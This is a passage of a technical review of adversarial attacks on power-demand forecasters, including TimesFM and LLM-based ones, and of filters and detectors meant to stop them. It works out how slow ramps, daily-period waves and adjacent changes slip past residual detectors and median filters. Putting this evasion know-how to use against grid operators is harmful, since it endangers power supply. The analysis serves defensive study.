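| 0.1 to 0.2 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 3.0% | 2.14% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.7% | 27.4% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 2.00% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 20.8% | 19.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.94% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 16.4% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.86% |

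Almost all of the integrated solution's success came from SAX. Two other checks that Yue tested separately missed more than 80% of even the largest attacks. Alternating with the forecaster helped a lot against large attacks, but the hybrid still missed 62.5% of the smallest ones.

The remaining error was highest for attacks of 0.1 to 0.2. The detector caught and repaired most of the larger attacks, which could have done more harm, and missed most of the smallest, which changed little. An attacker who knew these figures would choose a size in between. But the differences are small, and without the error on untouched data it is hard to say how much of the roughly 2% error came from the attacks.

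Studies of newer detectors report much better rates. Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection*, used five months of data from 2,089 smart meters in Egypt and attacked half of it with the three templates. Their detector summarises the data with principal component analysis and then learns a boundary around normal consumption. It caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean data.

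I would not read this as a solution to the problem of small attacks, because detection rates depend so heavily on attack size.

The even split between clean and attacked data also makes the detector look more useful than it would be if attacks were rare. If one record in 1,000 were attacked, a false rejection rate of 1.4% would produce about 14 false flags for every real attack.

Another recent approach is to look for false readings while fitting the forecaster. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) applies it to a standard regression model for load. In general, methods of this type can treat any reading as an outlier, but add a fixed penalty for each one. If that penalty is 2,500 and the penalty for an ordinary miss is its square, treating a reading as an outlier lowers the total only when the miss exceeds 50 MW. This is equivalent to the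 residual threshold, except that the benchmark and the flags are computed together. The attacks in the study raise or lower a random share of the load values by a given percentage. Such a method is well suited to scattered errors because most readings around them are still true. A small shift in the same direction across most of the data would be harder to find.

### Attacks through the weather and the training data

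An attacker can also corrupt a forecast by altering inputs other than the load readings. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, using a black-box attack that assumed very little knowledge. On a small test grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect), the wrong forecasts led with high probability to load shedding (cutting customers off). On a grid with 118 buses, tampering in a limited area threatened the whole system.

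If demand rises by 20 MW per degree in summer, a false temperature forecast that is 5 degrees too high adds 100 MW to the load forecast without changing any load readings. The utility finds the mistake only when actual demand comes in, after it has bought the power. A second source of weather data would make the attack harder, and the tool Yue describes takes independent weather data as an input.

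In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) attacked the training data while outlier detection was in place. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a paper on threats to power grids, reports that the forecaster was vulnerable whether the attack altered load, temperature or both.

To find good poison, an attacker has to try many candidates, and refitting the model after each would be slow. Liang and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the new regression model directly. The simplest case shows why this is possible. Ordinary least squares computes its coefficients as

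β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where y lists the past loads and X holds the calendar and weather data. If the attacker adds δ to the loads, the coefficients change by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ. The matrix in front of δ stays the same, so testing another candidate takes one multiplication. Liang and colleagues searched with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They then used the solution for the regression model to build attacks on others, including neural networks.

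A residual check can miss poisoned data because the benchmark model is fitted to that data. Suppose an attacker raises every Monday 6 pm reading for two years by 40 MW, which is below the check's 50 MW threshold. A regression with a separate term for that hour of the week will fit a value 40 MW higher, so the residuals stay at their normal size.

Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that poisoning can fool load forecasters that include a detection step. This is good evidence against the outlier detection of the time. It doesn't show how well a detector would catch a false history sent to a cleanly trained forecaster, where the attacker can falsify only 96 readings.

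### A foundation model as the benchmark

A forecaster trained on many kinds of series can supply a benchmark without any training on the utility's own data. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, built a detector this way from TimesFM. The model forecasts the next reading of each sensor, and a stretch of clean data shows how large its errors normally are. The detector then computes

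g = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where r lists the residuals of all sensors and Σ is their covariance in the clean stretch. For a single sensor, g is the squared residual divided by its usual variance. Readings that raise an alarm do not enter the history for later forecasts, which protects the benchmark from large jumps but not from changes too small to raise an alarm.

Anand and colleagues meant this as a second detector behind a conventional one, which predicts sensor readings from a physical model of the plant. They first worked out how badly an attacker who knows everything about the conventional detector can mislead it. The attacker maximises the error in the operator's estimate while keeping the probability of an alarm at each step below a chosen limit. For linear systems, the best attack has two parts:

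aₜ = (shift the detector already expects) + δₜ

The first part covers up the effect of earlier tampering. The second pushes the estimate further, by as much as the alarm limit allows.

With the utility's smoothing benchmark, this becomes an optimal slow ramp. If normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 MW and the attacker applies a constant push of 12 MW, the benchmark rises by a fifth of that push, 2.4 MW, every hour and is 230 MW too high after four days. With a threshold of 50 MW, the detector raises an alarm in about 3.0% of hours instead of 1.2%. That is roughly three alarms over the four days instead of one, which an operator could easily put down to chance.

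In a simulated power system with 14 buses and 34 measurements, the TimesFM detector caught the stealthy attack in all ten trials, while the conventional detector raised no alarms. TimesFM also did better against replay attacks, in which the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back in a loop. In a simulated mass-spring system, the conventional detector raised alarms for only three steps. TimesFM raised them continuously, but only from 20 steps after the replay began.

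These are fast physical systems, with 50 time steps a second in the power simulation, and hourly demand may behave differently. The stealthy attacker also did not know that the TimesFM detector existed, so the result mainly shows that an attack designed for one detector can fail against another. *Time Series Foundational Models* (2024) found that statistical and other deep-learning methods were more accurate and efficient than foundation models at anomaly detection.

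Anand and colleagues tested an attacker who could query the TimesFM detector and tried to evade both it and the conventional detector. On the mass-and-spring system with one sensor, an attack designed to evade only the conventional detector shifted the operator's estimate by 0.637. The attack designed to evade both shifted it by 0.007, 91 times less.

That is a striking drop, but the search behind it was short. It ran SPSA, the query method Uesato and colleagues used to break several image defences, for only 20 iterations in each of ten trials. Anand and colleagues then scaled the result to stay within the alarm limit. If the search had not yet found an effective shape, the scaling alone would have made the attack almost harmless. They call the experiment preliminary and leave a rigorous study of such attackers to future work.

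A stronger attacker might target the benchmark forecast. TimesFM was highly vulnerable to PGD in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but those attacks pushed its forecasts away from their clean values. To fool the detector, the attacker would have to push the forecast towards the next false reading, keeping the residual small, without raising an alarm beforehand. If the utility also uses TimesFM to forecast demand, a perturbation that distorts the demand forecast may fool the detector too.

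## Smoothing filters and attacks built from slow waves

A residual detector misses a slow ramp because its benchmark follows the false readings upward. Smoothing filters remove changes that are faster than those in ordinary demand, so a perturbation that varies as slowly as demand also passes through almost intact.

### Frequency and the three-point average

The frequency f of a wave is the number of cycles it completes per time step. In hourly data, a pattern that repeats once a day has a frequency of 1/24. The fastest wave that hourly readings can show goes up one hour and down the next, so its frequency is 1/2. Any four-day history of 96 hourly readings is the sum of its mean and waves that complete a whole number of cycles, from 1 to 48, in that time.

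A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and weakens the fast ones. The simplest example is a moving average that replaces each reading with the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

x̃ₜ = (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ + xₜ₊₁) / 3

If the input is a wave, xₜ = cos(2πft), the two neighbours add up to 2cos(2πf) · cos(2πft). The output is therefore the same wave multiplied by a constant, and the size of that constant is the filter's gain:

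gain = |1 + 2cos(2πf)| / 3

A perturbation that alternates between +20 and −20 MW every hour has f = 1/2. Since cos(π) = −1, the gain is 1/3 and the filter leaves 6.7 of the 20 MW. A wave that rises to +20 MW and falls to −20 MW once a day has f = 1/24. Since cos(15°) is about 0.966, the gain is 0.977 and 19.5 MW remain.

| Period of the wave | Share that the three-point average keeps |
|---|---|
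| 2 hours | 33% |
| 3 hours | 0% |
| 6 hours | 67% |
| 12 hours | 91% |
| 24 hours | 98% |

The random pattern of +20s and −20s that DGA adds to a history contains all frequencies in equal measure. On average, the three-point average cuts its squared size to a third, so its typical size falls from 20 to 11.5 MW. A sharper filter can split the history into its waves, delete every wave with a period under 8 hours, and add up the rest. This would cut the random pattern to about 10 MW but leave the daily wave at 20 MW.

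An attacker needs very little information to exploit this, unlike the attackers in the image study by Sitawarin and colleagues, who had to find out which processing step they faced. Any smoothing filter useful for demand forecasting has to let the daily cycle through, so a perturbation with a 24-hour period will pass through nearly all of them. Even DGA would need only a small change. If the attacker chose one random sign for every six hours instead of every hour, the three-point average would leave at least 70% of the perturbation's squared size.

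### What a slow wave can do to a forecast

A perturbation can pass the filter and still do little damage. The simple forecaster that extends the last hour's change, ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅, reacts strongly to fast perturbations and weakly to slow ones. The table gives the largest shift in its forecast for three perturbations of at most 20 MW, with and without averaging over the last three readings.

| Perturbation | Shift without filter | Shift with filter |
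|---|---|---|
| Alternates every hour | 60 MW | 20 MW |
| Wave with a 24-hour period | 21.3 MW | 20.8 MW |
| Constant | 20 MW | 20 MW |

The filter removes the advantage of the fast attack and barely affects the other two. That is still useful for this forecaster, because the slow attacks were never very harmful. However, the worst perturbation of any shape shifts the filtered forecast by 33.3 MW, as calculated earlier. The value of smoothing depends on how strongly the forecaster amplifies slow changes, and a large neural network may amplify them much more than this formula does.

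Some slow changes to the input are certain to distort the forecast. According to Zhang and colleagues, four of the six forecasters they tested (TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai) normalise each history and reverse the normalisation on the forecast. This includes subtracting the history's mean and later adding it back, so raising all 96 readings by 20 MW raises every forecast value by 20 MW. The attacker can do this without querying the model, and no averaging filter reduces the effect.

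Some evidence suggests that smoothing works against fast attacks. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) tested Gaussian smoothing, a moving average that gives nearby readings more weight, as a defence for classifiers. It lowered the attack success rate for most models, which the paper attributes to the filter removing the high frequencies that one of the attacks relied on. Adding random noise worked less well against that attack, probably because noise only masks the fast part of a perturbation.

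### Filtering the newest reading

The centred average needs the reading after the one it smooths, so smoothing the newest reading, x₉₆, would require x₉₇, which nobody has measured yet. This is a problem because forecasters are most sensitive to the readings nearest the forecast.

To get around the gap, the utility can average the last three readings, or fill in a value for x₉₇ by repeating x₉₆ or extending the last hour's change. It can also fit a straight line to the most recent readings and use the line's value at hour 96. The table compares how much of a 20 MW change to x₉₆ survives in the smoothed value under each option, and how far the smoothed value falls behind when demand climbs steadily by 30 MW an hour.

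| Treatment of the newest reading | Left of a 20 MW change | Error on a steady climb |
|---|---|---|
| Average the last three readings | 6.7 MW | 30 MW too low |
| Repeat x₉₆ as x₉₇ | 13.3 MW | 10 MW too low |
| Extend the last change to get x₉₇ | 20 MW | none |
| Fit a line to the last three readings | 16.7 MW | none |
| Fit a line to the last seven readings | 9.3 MW | none |

Extending the last change to estimate the next reading gives x₉₇ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅. The average of x₉₅, x₉₆ and this value is exactly x₉₆, so the filter leaves the newest reading unchanged.

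The line through seven readings has the best results in the table, but it is inaccurate when demand changes direction. Suppose demand climbs by 30 MW an hour and then drops by 30 MW in the next hour. The fitted line still slopes upward and puts the newest value 32 MW too high. This error is larger than the 20 MW perturbation the filter is meant to remove, and a morning or evening peak would cause an error of this kind every day.

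Standard smoothers have the same problem with the newest readings. Savitzky–Golay smoothing fits a curve to a window of readings, and at the end of a history that window has to be one-sided. Kalman smoothing uses later readings to correct earlier estimates, so it cannot correct the newest estimate this way. A filter that splits the whole history into waves treats the history as if it repeated, so it blends the newest reading, x₉₆, with x₁, from almost four days before. With exactly four days of data, the hours of the day match up, but a Monday may be blended with a Thursday.

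Shi and colleagues tested their wavelet filter against DGA and also against GenIAS, a generator that produces realistic anomalies by altering a neural network's compressed version of a series. Against GenIAS on the American regional data, the filter removed 83% of the error in the history. Time-LLM's forecasts moved 89% closer to the clean ones, but TimesFM's moved only 22% closer. On Romanian data the figures were 81% for the history, 88% for Time-LLM and 14% for TimesFM. Poor cleaning at the end of the history could help to explain why TimesFM's forecasts recovered so much less.

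The input error is a total over all 256 readings in the history, so a few badly cleaned readings at the end would barely change it. If TimesFM relies heavily on those readings, its forecast would stay wrong. The filter may instead have removed the fast part of the perturbation and left the slow part, to which TimesFM may mainly react. The published figures fit both explanations.

### Stronger filters and real peaks

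A utility could try to remove slow perturbations by averaging over more hours. The gain of an average over w readings is

gain = |sin(πfw) / (w · sin(πf))|

A moving average over three hourly readings keeps 98% of a daily wave's amplitude. This share falls to 87% with seven readings, 58% with 13 and zero with 24.

But the filter's gain depends only on frequency, so it shrinks the daily cycle of real demand by the same proportion as a daily perturbation. Suppose real demand swings 200 MW above and below its mean every day. The 13-hour average takes 8.3 MW off a 20 MW daily perturbation and 83 MW off the real peak. The 24-hour average removes the perturbation, along with all information about when demand peaks.

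Longer averages also add delay if they use only past readings. An average of the last w hourly readings lags demand by (w − 1)/2 hours, which is one hour for three readings and six hours for 13. A forecaster trained on unfiltered histories would not correct for this delay and would predict the evening peak too late.

Nonlinear filters can do somewhat better because their effect depends on the size of a fluctuation as well as its speed. The wavelet filter that Shi and colleagues use shrinks small, fast fluctuations but keeps most of a large one, such as a sudden real jump in demand. A median filter, which takes the middle reading of a window, removes isolated spikes well but also lets slow waves through.

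Shi and colleagues measured how much each filter distorted clean histories that their detector had flagged by mistake. Savitzky–Golay smoothing distorted them by 2.9%, Kalman smoothing by 2.4% and a wavelet filter with fixed settings by 2.0%. Their adaptive filter, which uses the customer's own past data, distorted them by 0.6%. This figure includes the safety check that rejects histories with no similar past stretch.

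Unusual demand made the adaptive filter less effective. In ordinary conditions, it removed 62% of the input error, and 2.1% of its repairs made the forecast more than 1% worse. When the reference history came from a different season, it removed 43% of the error and harmed 8.4% of forecasts. During rare events, when a utility most needs to know whether a peak is real, it removed only 29% and harmed 9.7%, even though the safety check had already rejected 45% of the flagged histories.

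### The Universal Fourier Attack

The clearest test of a slow attack against a filter comes from classification. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) built a perturbation to survive low-pass filtering and tested it on two datasets. One contains one-second clips of ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go". The other contains voltage recordings from 20 household devices, and the classifier has to name the device.

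The attack is universal, which means that a single perturbation v has to fool the classifier on most inputs. The attacker computes it once, in advance, and can then play it in a loop while someone else records. Training adjusts the strength and timing of each wave in v with three aims:

1. The classifier should give the wrong answer for x + v.
2. The perturbation should work wherever in the loop the recording starts, so each training step shifts v by a random amount of time.
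3. No wave in x + v should be more than twice as strong as the same wave in the clean input x. Training penalises any excess.

The last aim is to keep the attack out of frequencies that have little or no energy in the real data. If a voice has almost no energy at 6 kHz, the attack can add almost none there. For the final fifth of training, Coda and colleagues measured the excess on a logarithmic scale, so that excess energy in very weak waves also counted.

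In the filter test, the defender passes every input through a low-pass filter and classifies it with a network trained on clean data filtered the same way. Coda and colleagues ran this test with a range of cutoffs, the frequencies above which the filter removes everything, and counted how often each attack changed a correct answer. They compared their own attack with a version without the frequency penalty and with two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a universal perturbation without a frequency limit.

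| Recordings | Attack | Success at the highest cutoff | Success at low cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Universal Fourier Attack | about 40% | at least 32% |
| Speech | The other attacks | about 40% | below 20% |
| Device voltage | Universal Fourier Attack | about 82% | about 82% |
| Device voltage | FGSM and standard universal attack | about 70% | below 40% |

On speech, the other attacks' success rates fell below 20% at cutoffs of 500 Hz or lower. The version without the frequency penalty also lost much of its success under filtering. It differs from the full attack only in the frequencies it may use, so the full attack's robustness to filtering came from its choice of frequencies.

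These results measure how well the attack transfers, because Coda and colleagues trained it on an unfiltered classifier and did not adjust it to any of the filtered ones. Without a filter, they compared a white-box attack with a black-box attack on a second model that had the same architecture and training data but different weights. With the perturbation at a tenth of the signal's power, white-box success on speech was 30% to 37% and black-box success was 15% to 20%. On the device recordings, both were between 70% and 73%. An attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data would probably do worse.

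The frequency limit made the attack weaker. Coda and colleagues tested the speech attack on Deep Speech, a speech-to-text system, with the perturbation at about a third of the signal's power. The full attack caused errors in 51% of the transcripts that had been correct, hardly more than the 48% for random noise. With only the looser, non-logarithmic penalty, the figure was 74%. Closely matching the spectrum of real data makes a perturbation hard to filter out, but it also leaves the attacker fewer ways to cause errors.

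The perturbations were also large by the standards of forecasting attacks. If demand swings 200 MW above and below its mean, a perturbation with a tenth of that swing's power is typically 45 MW, more than twice the 20 MW limit in the utility's example. Coda and colleagues also set each attack's strength separately so that all of them started from similar success rates in the filter test. The table therefore shows how much filtering weakened each attack, but not which attack is strongest at a given size.

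Low-pass filters can also be part of a detector. The defender classifies an input before and after a mild transformation, such as compression or halving the sampling rate, and flags the input if the two answers differ too much. Coda and colleagues scored four such detectors by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored from 0.65 to 0.95 against the standard attacks, but only 0.52 to 0.60 against the Universal Fourier Attack, because the classifier gives the same wrong answer both times when the perturbation survives the transformation.

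### From classifiers to forecasters

Coda and colleagues' success rates can't be converted into an MAE, because a classifier's answer changes only when the perturbation moves the input across a decision boundary, while a forecast shifts a little with every change to the history.

A defender also cannot filter a forecaster's inputs as heavily as a classifier's. At 16,000 samples a second, a cutoff of 500 Hz keeps only waves with a period of at least 32 samples. Applied to hourly demand, the same filter would delete the daily cycle, which has a period of 24 samples. Coda and colleagues also retrained their classifier for every cutoff, whereas a cleaning defence does not retrain the forecaster, so the smoothed histories would differ from the data it was trained on.

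Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the query attack SimBA on forecasting models. One version changed single readings, another added slow waves, and a third added wavelets, which are short patterns of different lengths. With no filter in place, the wavelets did the most damage and the slow waves the least. The slow waves may have done less damage partly because an attack limited to them has fewer directions to try.

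Shi and colleagues put filters in front of forecasters, but neither DGA nor GenIAS is restricted to slow waves. The gain formula guarantees that a slow perturbation passes through a moving average, whatever model comes after it. We can only infer from the classification results that a slow perturbation would damage a smoothed neural forecaster more than a fast one would.

Attackers can already control how quickly a perturbation varies. *FABLE* (2025), an attack on weather forecasting models, splits the input into slow and fast components across time, latitude and longitude, and can set a different perturbation size for each. An attacker who expected smoothing could put most of the change into the slow components. *Fre-CW* (2025) instead steers a forecast towards a target sequence and measures the remaining distance at each hour and at each frequency. This controls the frequencies in the forecast,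 but the perturbation to the input history can still vary quickly.

### Choosing frequencies with 200 queries

*TSFAdv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a black-box attack that chooses its frequencies based on the forecaster's behaviour. It tests how sensitive the forecaster is to changes in the strength and timing of different waves, and uses the results to guide a search that queries the model.

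The search method is Natural Evolution Strategies. The attacker draws n random perturbations u₁ to uₙ, submits the history with each of them added at a small scale σ, and records the damage L. The gradient estimate is an average of the perturbations, weighted by damage:

g ≈ [L(x + σu₁) · u₁ + … + L(x + σuₙ) · uₙ] / (nσ)

Perturbations that raise the error pull the estimate towards themselves. The attacker moves the history in the direction of g and repeats.

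If all 96 readings can change independently, most random changes do little to help the attacker. *TSFAdv* had a budget of 200 queries, enough for only two complete estimates when testing one reading at a time. An attacker who used only the ten slowest waves would have 20 numbers to estimate, a strength and a timing for each wave. Each estimate would take 21 queries, so the same budget would allow nine rounds. Guiding the search by frequency can save queries in a similar way, whichever frequencies it focuses on.

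Across seven forecasting architectures, *TSFAdv* reports median gains of 38.78% in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance and 26.47% in slope misalignment error. DTW aligns two curves by stretching and compressing the time axis, then measures the distance between them. Slope misalignment error concerns whether the forecast moves in the right direction. Both metrics capture changes in a forecast's shape that the average hourly error can hide, but neither measures the error in megawatts.

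An attack that shifts the timing of a wave is particularly hard for a smoothing filter to remove. If demand follows a daily wave of 200 MW, an attacker with a limit of 20 MW per reading can delay the whole wave by about 23 minutes. The difference between the true and delayed waves is also a wave with a 24-hour period, so the three-point average keeps 98% of it. The smoothed history looks like an ordinary day on which everything happened slightly late. The resulting delay in the forecast would show up in the MSE but hardly at all in DTW.

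*TSFAdv* concludes that existing defences are ineffective against manipulation in the frequency domain. Whether this holds for smoothing depends on which frequencies the forecaster is most sensitive to. If it reacts most to waves with periods of two or three hours, even a short moving average will remove most of the attack. But a utility whose forecaster reacts most to the daily cycle can't filter out the attack without also removing the demand pattern it wants to forecast. A utility could check this by adding waves of different periods to its past data and measuring how far the forecasts move, with and without the filter.

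## Attacks that touch few time steps or stay consistent over time

An attack built from slow waves changes all 96 readings slightly, but many attackers can't reach that many. Someone who controls a data link for a few hours can alter only a handful of readings. An attacker who falsifies readings at the meter can't pick a new false value for each forecast, because each value stays in the record and appears in the next 96 histories.

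### Choosing nine readings out of 96

*Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, lets the attacker change about 10% of the history. For the utility, that means at most nine readings:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ 9

There are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose nine readings from 96, so the attacker cannot try them all. The paper uses a method based on subspace pursuit, a search technique from signal processing. In its usual form, the search would run like this:

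1. Score each reading by how much a change to it would help the attack, and keep the nine best.
2. With those nine changes in place, score the other readings again and add the nine best, which gives 18 candidates.
3. Find the best perturbation of the 18 candidates and keep the nine readings with the largest changes.
4. Repeat until the damage stops growing.

Subspace pursuit can drop a reading that looked promising at first but became redundant once the attacker had changed others, whereas a simpler search would add one reading at a time and never remove any.

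The attack significantly degraded forecasts from TimeGPT, Time-LLM and LLMTime, including LLMTime with each of the four language models that Liu and colleagues had used. The abstract includes no error figures and no test against a filter or detector. Ma and colleagues' detector, which compares forecasts from shortened histories, missed only 1.0% of histories altered by a sparse attack, but that attack changed 40% of the readings.

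How much an attacker loses by changing only nine readings depends on how the forecaster weights its history. If a linear forecaster gave all 96 readings equal weight, nine changes would have to be 213 MW each to do as much damage as 96 changes of 20 MW. But the forecaster that extends the last hour's change, ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅, uses only two readings, so an attacker who can change those two by 20 MW each can still shift the forecast by the full 60 MW. Real forecasters lie between these extremes. They usually react most strongly to the newest readings, but Zhang and colleagues found that Moirai also had sensitive positions elsewhere, perhaps because it processes the history in blocks.

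An attack limited to a percentage of the readings can also change more of them when the history is longer. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the history from 128 to 512 readings and let PGD alter half of them, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold.

### Learning to imitate a sparse attack

nVITA, an earlier black-box attack, changes a fixed number n of values. It describes each change by its time step, the variable it affects and its size, and it searches with differential evolution. This method keeps a group of candidate attacks and creates new ones by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it does more damage.

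nVITA's search needs many queries. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it with 15 candidates for up to 60 rounds and let it change one value per history. If each candidate takes one query per round, attacking one history takes up to about 900 queries. Ma and colleagues used a TimeGPT plan with 10,000 calls a month, which would be enough for about 11 histories a month at that maximum.

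Xiao and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate nVITA. They ran nVITA on 100 histories and recorded which value it changed and by how much. The network learned to predict both from the clean history and could then attack new histories without any queries.

They tested the imitation on 150 other histories from each of four datasets. The table shows the results for German electricity consumption with the largest perturbation limit, 20% of the data's range. If the utility's demand ranges from 800 to 1,200 MW, the limit is 80 MW. The table reports root relative squared error, which is 1 for a forecast that always predicts the average. FGSM, a white-box attack, changes every value by the full limit in the direction given by the gradient.

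| Forecaster | Clean | Imitation | Imitation, enlarged 1.75 times | nVITA, one value | FGSM, all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.769 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.790 | 0.986 |

nVITA added about half as much error by changing one value as FGSM did by changing every value. The effect depends on the data, though, and on an oil price series nVITA barely changed any forecaster's error.

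In the table, the imitation added only 23% to 44% as much error as nVITA, though Xiao and colleagues describe their performance as comparable. The enlarged version came closer, but an enlarged change can exceed the limit set for nVITA. On some other data the imitation added more error than nVITA, for instance against both recurrent networks on New Zealand temperatures with a limit of 5%. On the exchange-rate and oil data, the imitation picked the same time step as nVITA in at most 20% of cases.

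The imitation also needs about 90,000 queries for its training examples, so it saves queries only if the attacker plans to attack many more histories. The bigger advantage may be that the attacker can make these queries weeks in advance, so a defender who searches the logs for a burst of nearly identical histories would find nothing at the time of the attack. The attacker might also be able to send the queries to a substitute model. Imitations trained on attacks against one recurrent network worked about as well on the other, though those trained on attacks against the convolutional network did less damage to the recurrent ones.

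Xiao and colleagues did not test any of these attacks against a filter or detector. A median filter works best when only a single value has been altered.

### What a median filter removes

A three-point median filter replaces each reading with the middle one of three, after sorting the reading and its two neighbours by size:

x̃ₜ = median(xₜ₋₁, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

In the table, demand climbs by 10 MW an hour. The attacker raises either one reading or two adjacent readings by 80 MW.

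| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,030 | 1,040 | 1,050 |
| One reading raised | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,030 | 1,040 | 1,050 |
| After the median filter | | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,040 | 1,040 | |
| Two readings raised | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,110 | 1,040 | 1,050 |
| After the median filter | | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,050 | |

The median filter removes the single spike and leaves errors of at most 10 MW. A three-point average would spread the spike over three readings and make each 27 MW too high. But when two adjacent readings are false, they outnumber the true one in any three-reading window that contains both, so the median is a false value.

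A five-point median removes two adjacent false readings but not three. It also removes more real data. The three-point median turns a one-hour evening peak of 1,200 MW, with 1,100 MW on either side, into 1,100 MW, and the five-point median does the same to a two-hour peak.

The three-point median filter alters a reading only if it is higher than both its neighbours or lower than both, so small changes can pass through even when they are isolated. If demand climbs from 970 to 1,000 to 1,030 MW and the attacker raises the middle reading by 20 MW, it is still the middle value, so the filter returns 1,020 MW and does not remove any of the change.

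An outlier detector has the same difficulty with small changes. With the same 50 MW threshold and 20 MW standard deviation, a residual detector flags 1.2% of clean readings and 6.7% of readings the attacker has raised by 20 MW. Changing nine of the 96 readings this way raises the expected number of flags in the history from 1.2 to 1.7, an increase too small for an operator to notice.

### Medians and the newest readings

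The newest reading, x₉₆, has no later neighbour. If the utility repeats x₉₆ to fill the gap, the median of x₉₅, x₉₆ and x₉₆ is always x₉₆, so the filter never changes the reading that usually matters most. The utility could instead take the median of each reading and the two before it. The table shows how this affects the forecaster ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅ when demand is flat and the attacker can change each reading by up to 20 MW.

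| Filter | Shift from the attack tuned on the bare forecaster | Largest possible shift | Altered readings needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 MW | 60 MW | 2 |
| Average of the last three readings | 6.7 MW | 33.3 MW | 4 |
| Median of the last three readings | 0 MW | 60 MW | 4 |

An attacker who lowers x₉₃ and x₉₄ by 20 MW and raises x₉₅ and x₉₆ by 20 MW still gets the full 60 MW against the median, because the median of the last three readings is 20 MW too high and the median before it is 20 MW too low. A test with only the unadapted attack would miss this and make the median look perfect. The average reduces the worst case, whereas the median only increases the number of readings the attacker has to change. When demand climbs by 30 MW an hour, the median loses even that benefit, and two changes are enough again.

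When demand is flat, this attack is hard to find by querying. Changing a single reading never affects the forecast, so an attacker who tests readings one at a time gets 96 estimates of zero. The attacker has to change two readings together to learn anything.

A median filter should therefore stop the imitation of nVITA, and nVITA itself when it changes one value by 80 MW in the middle of a calm stretch. It should not stop the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which by default change an unbroken stretch at the end of the history. The Temporally Sparse Attack falls between these cases because it can alter up to about 10% of the readings, including adjacent ones. Nine positions drawn at random from 96 include at least two neighbours 56% of the time, and a search that favours the sensitive readings near the end would probably produce more adjacent readings.

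### Choosing when to attack

INTARG, the attack by Tokgoz and colleagues, attacks only at selected moments to save effort and leaves most of the data stream unchanged. It is a white-box attack on a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead.

INTARG uses prediction intervals to decide when to attack. Besides its best estimate, the system produces a range, such as 980 to 1,020 MW, that should contain the next reading with a set probability. It calculates lower and upper bounds, then widens the range until it contains enough of the true values in a set of past data. With a target attack rate of 10%, INTARG attacks whenever the current interval is at least as wide as 90% of recent ones.

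The paper explains this rule inconsistently. In one passage, intervals are wide in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones, which is the usual meaning. In another, a wider interval means higher confidence, and the paper presents INTARG as attacking when the forecaster is most confident. Under the usual meaning, INTARG attacks when the forecaster is least confident. Many of the attacks in the paper's example fall in periods of peak demand, which fits this reading.

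Tokgoz and colleagues compared INTARG with a non-selective attack of the kind Krishan and colleagues used. The table gives results for the smallest perturbation limit, 5% of the data's range. RMSE is the square root of the MSE, and the F1 scores are a detector's. Momentum FGSM takes several FGSM steps and carries part of each step into the next. BIM also takes several steps, but without momentum.

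| Data | Attack method | RMSE, INTARG | RMSE, non-selective | F1, INTARG | F1, non-selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | FGSM | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| One household | BIM | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| One household | Momentum FGSM | 0.295 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.581 |
| 25 Texas houses | FGSM | 0.230 | 0.098 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| 25 Texas houses | BIM | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
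| 25 Texas houses | Momentum FGSM | 0.242 | 0.104 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

The abstract's figure of an error up to 2.42 times higher comes from BIM on the Texas houses. It compares INTARG with the non-selective attack, so it does not measure how much worse the forecasts were than clean ones.

The figure is hard to interpret even as a comparison of attacks, because Tokgoz and colleagues calculated the RMSE only over the attacked time steps, and INTARG picks time steps that are probably hard to forecast anyway. The results omit the clean error at those time steps, which a fair comparison would need. On the single household, tripling the perturbation limit doubled the RMSE of non-selective FGSM, from 0.117 to 0.237, but raised INTARG's only from 0.253 to 0.297. This smaller increase would be expected if much of INTARG's 0.253 was ordinary forecasting error.

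### Detecting attacks by local dimension

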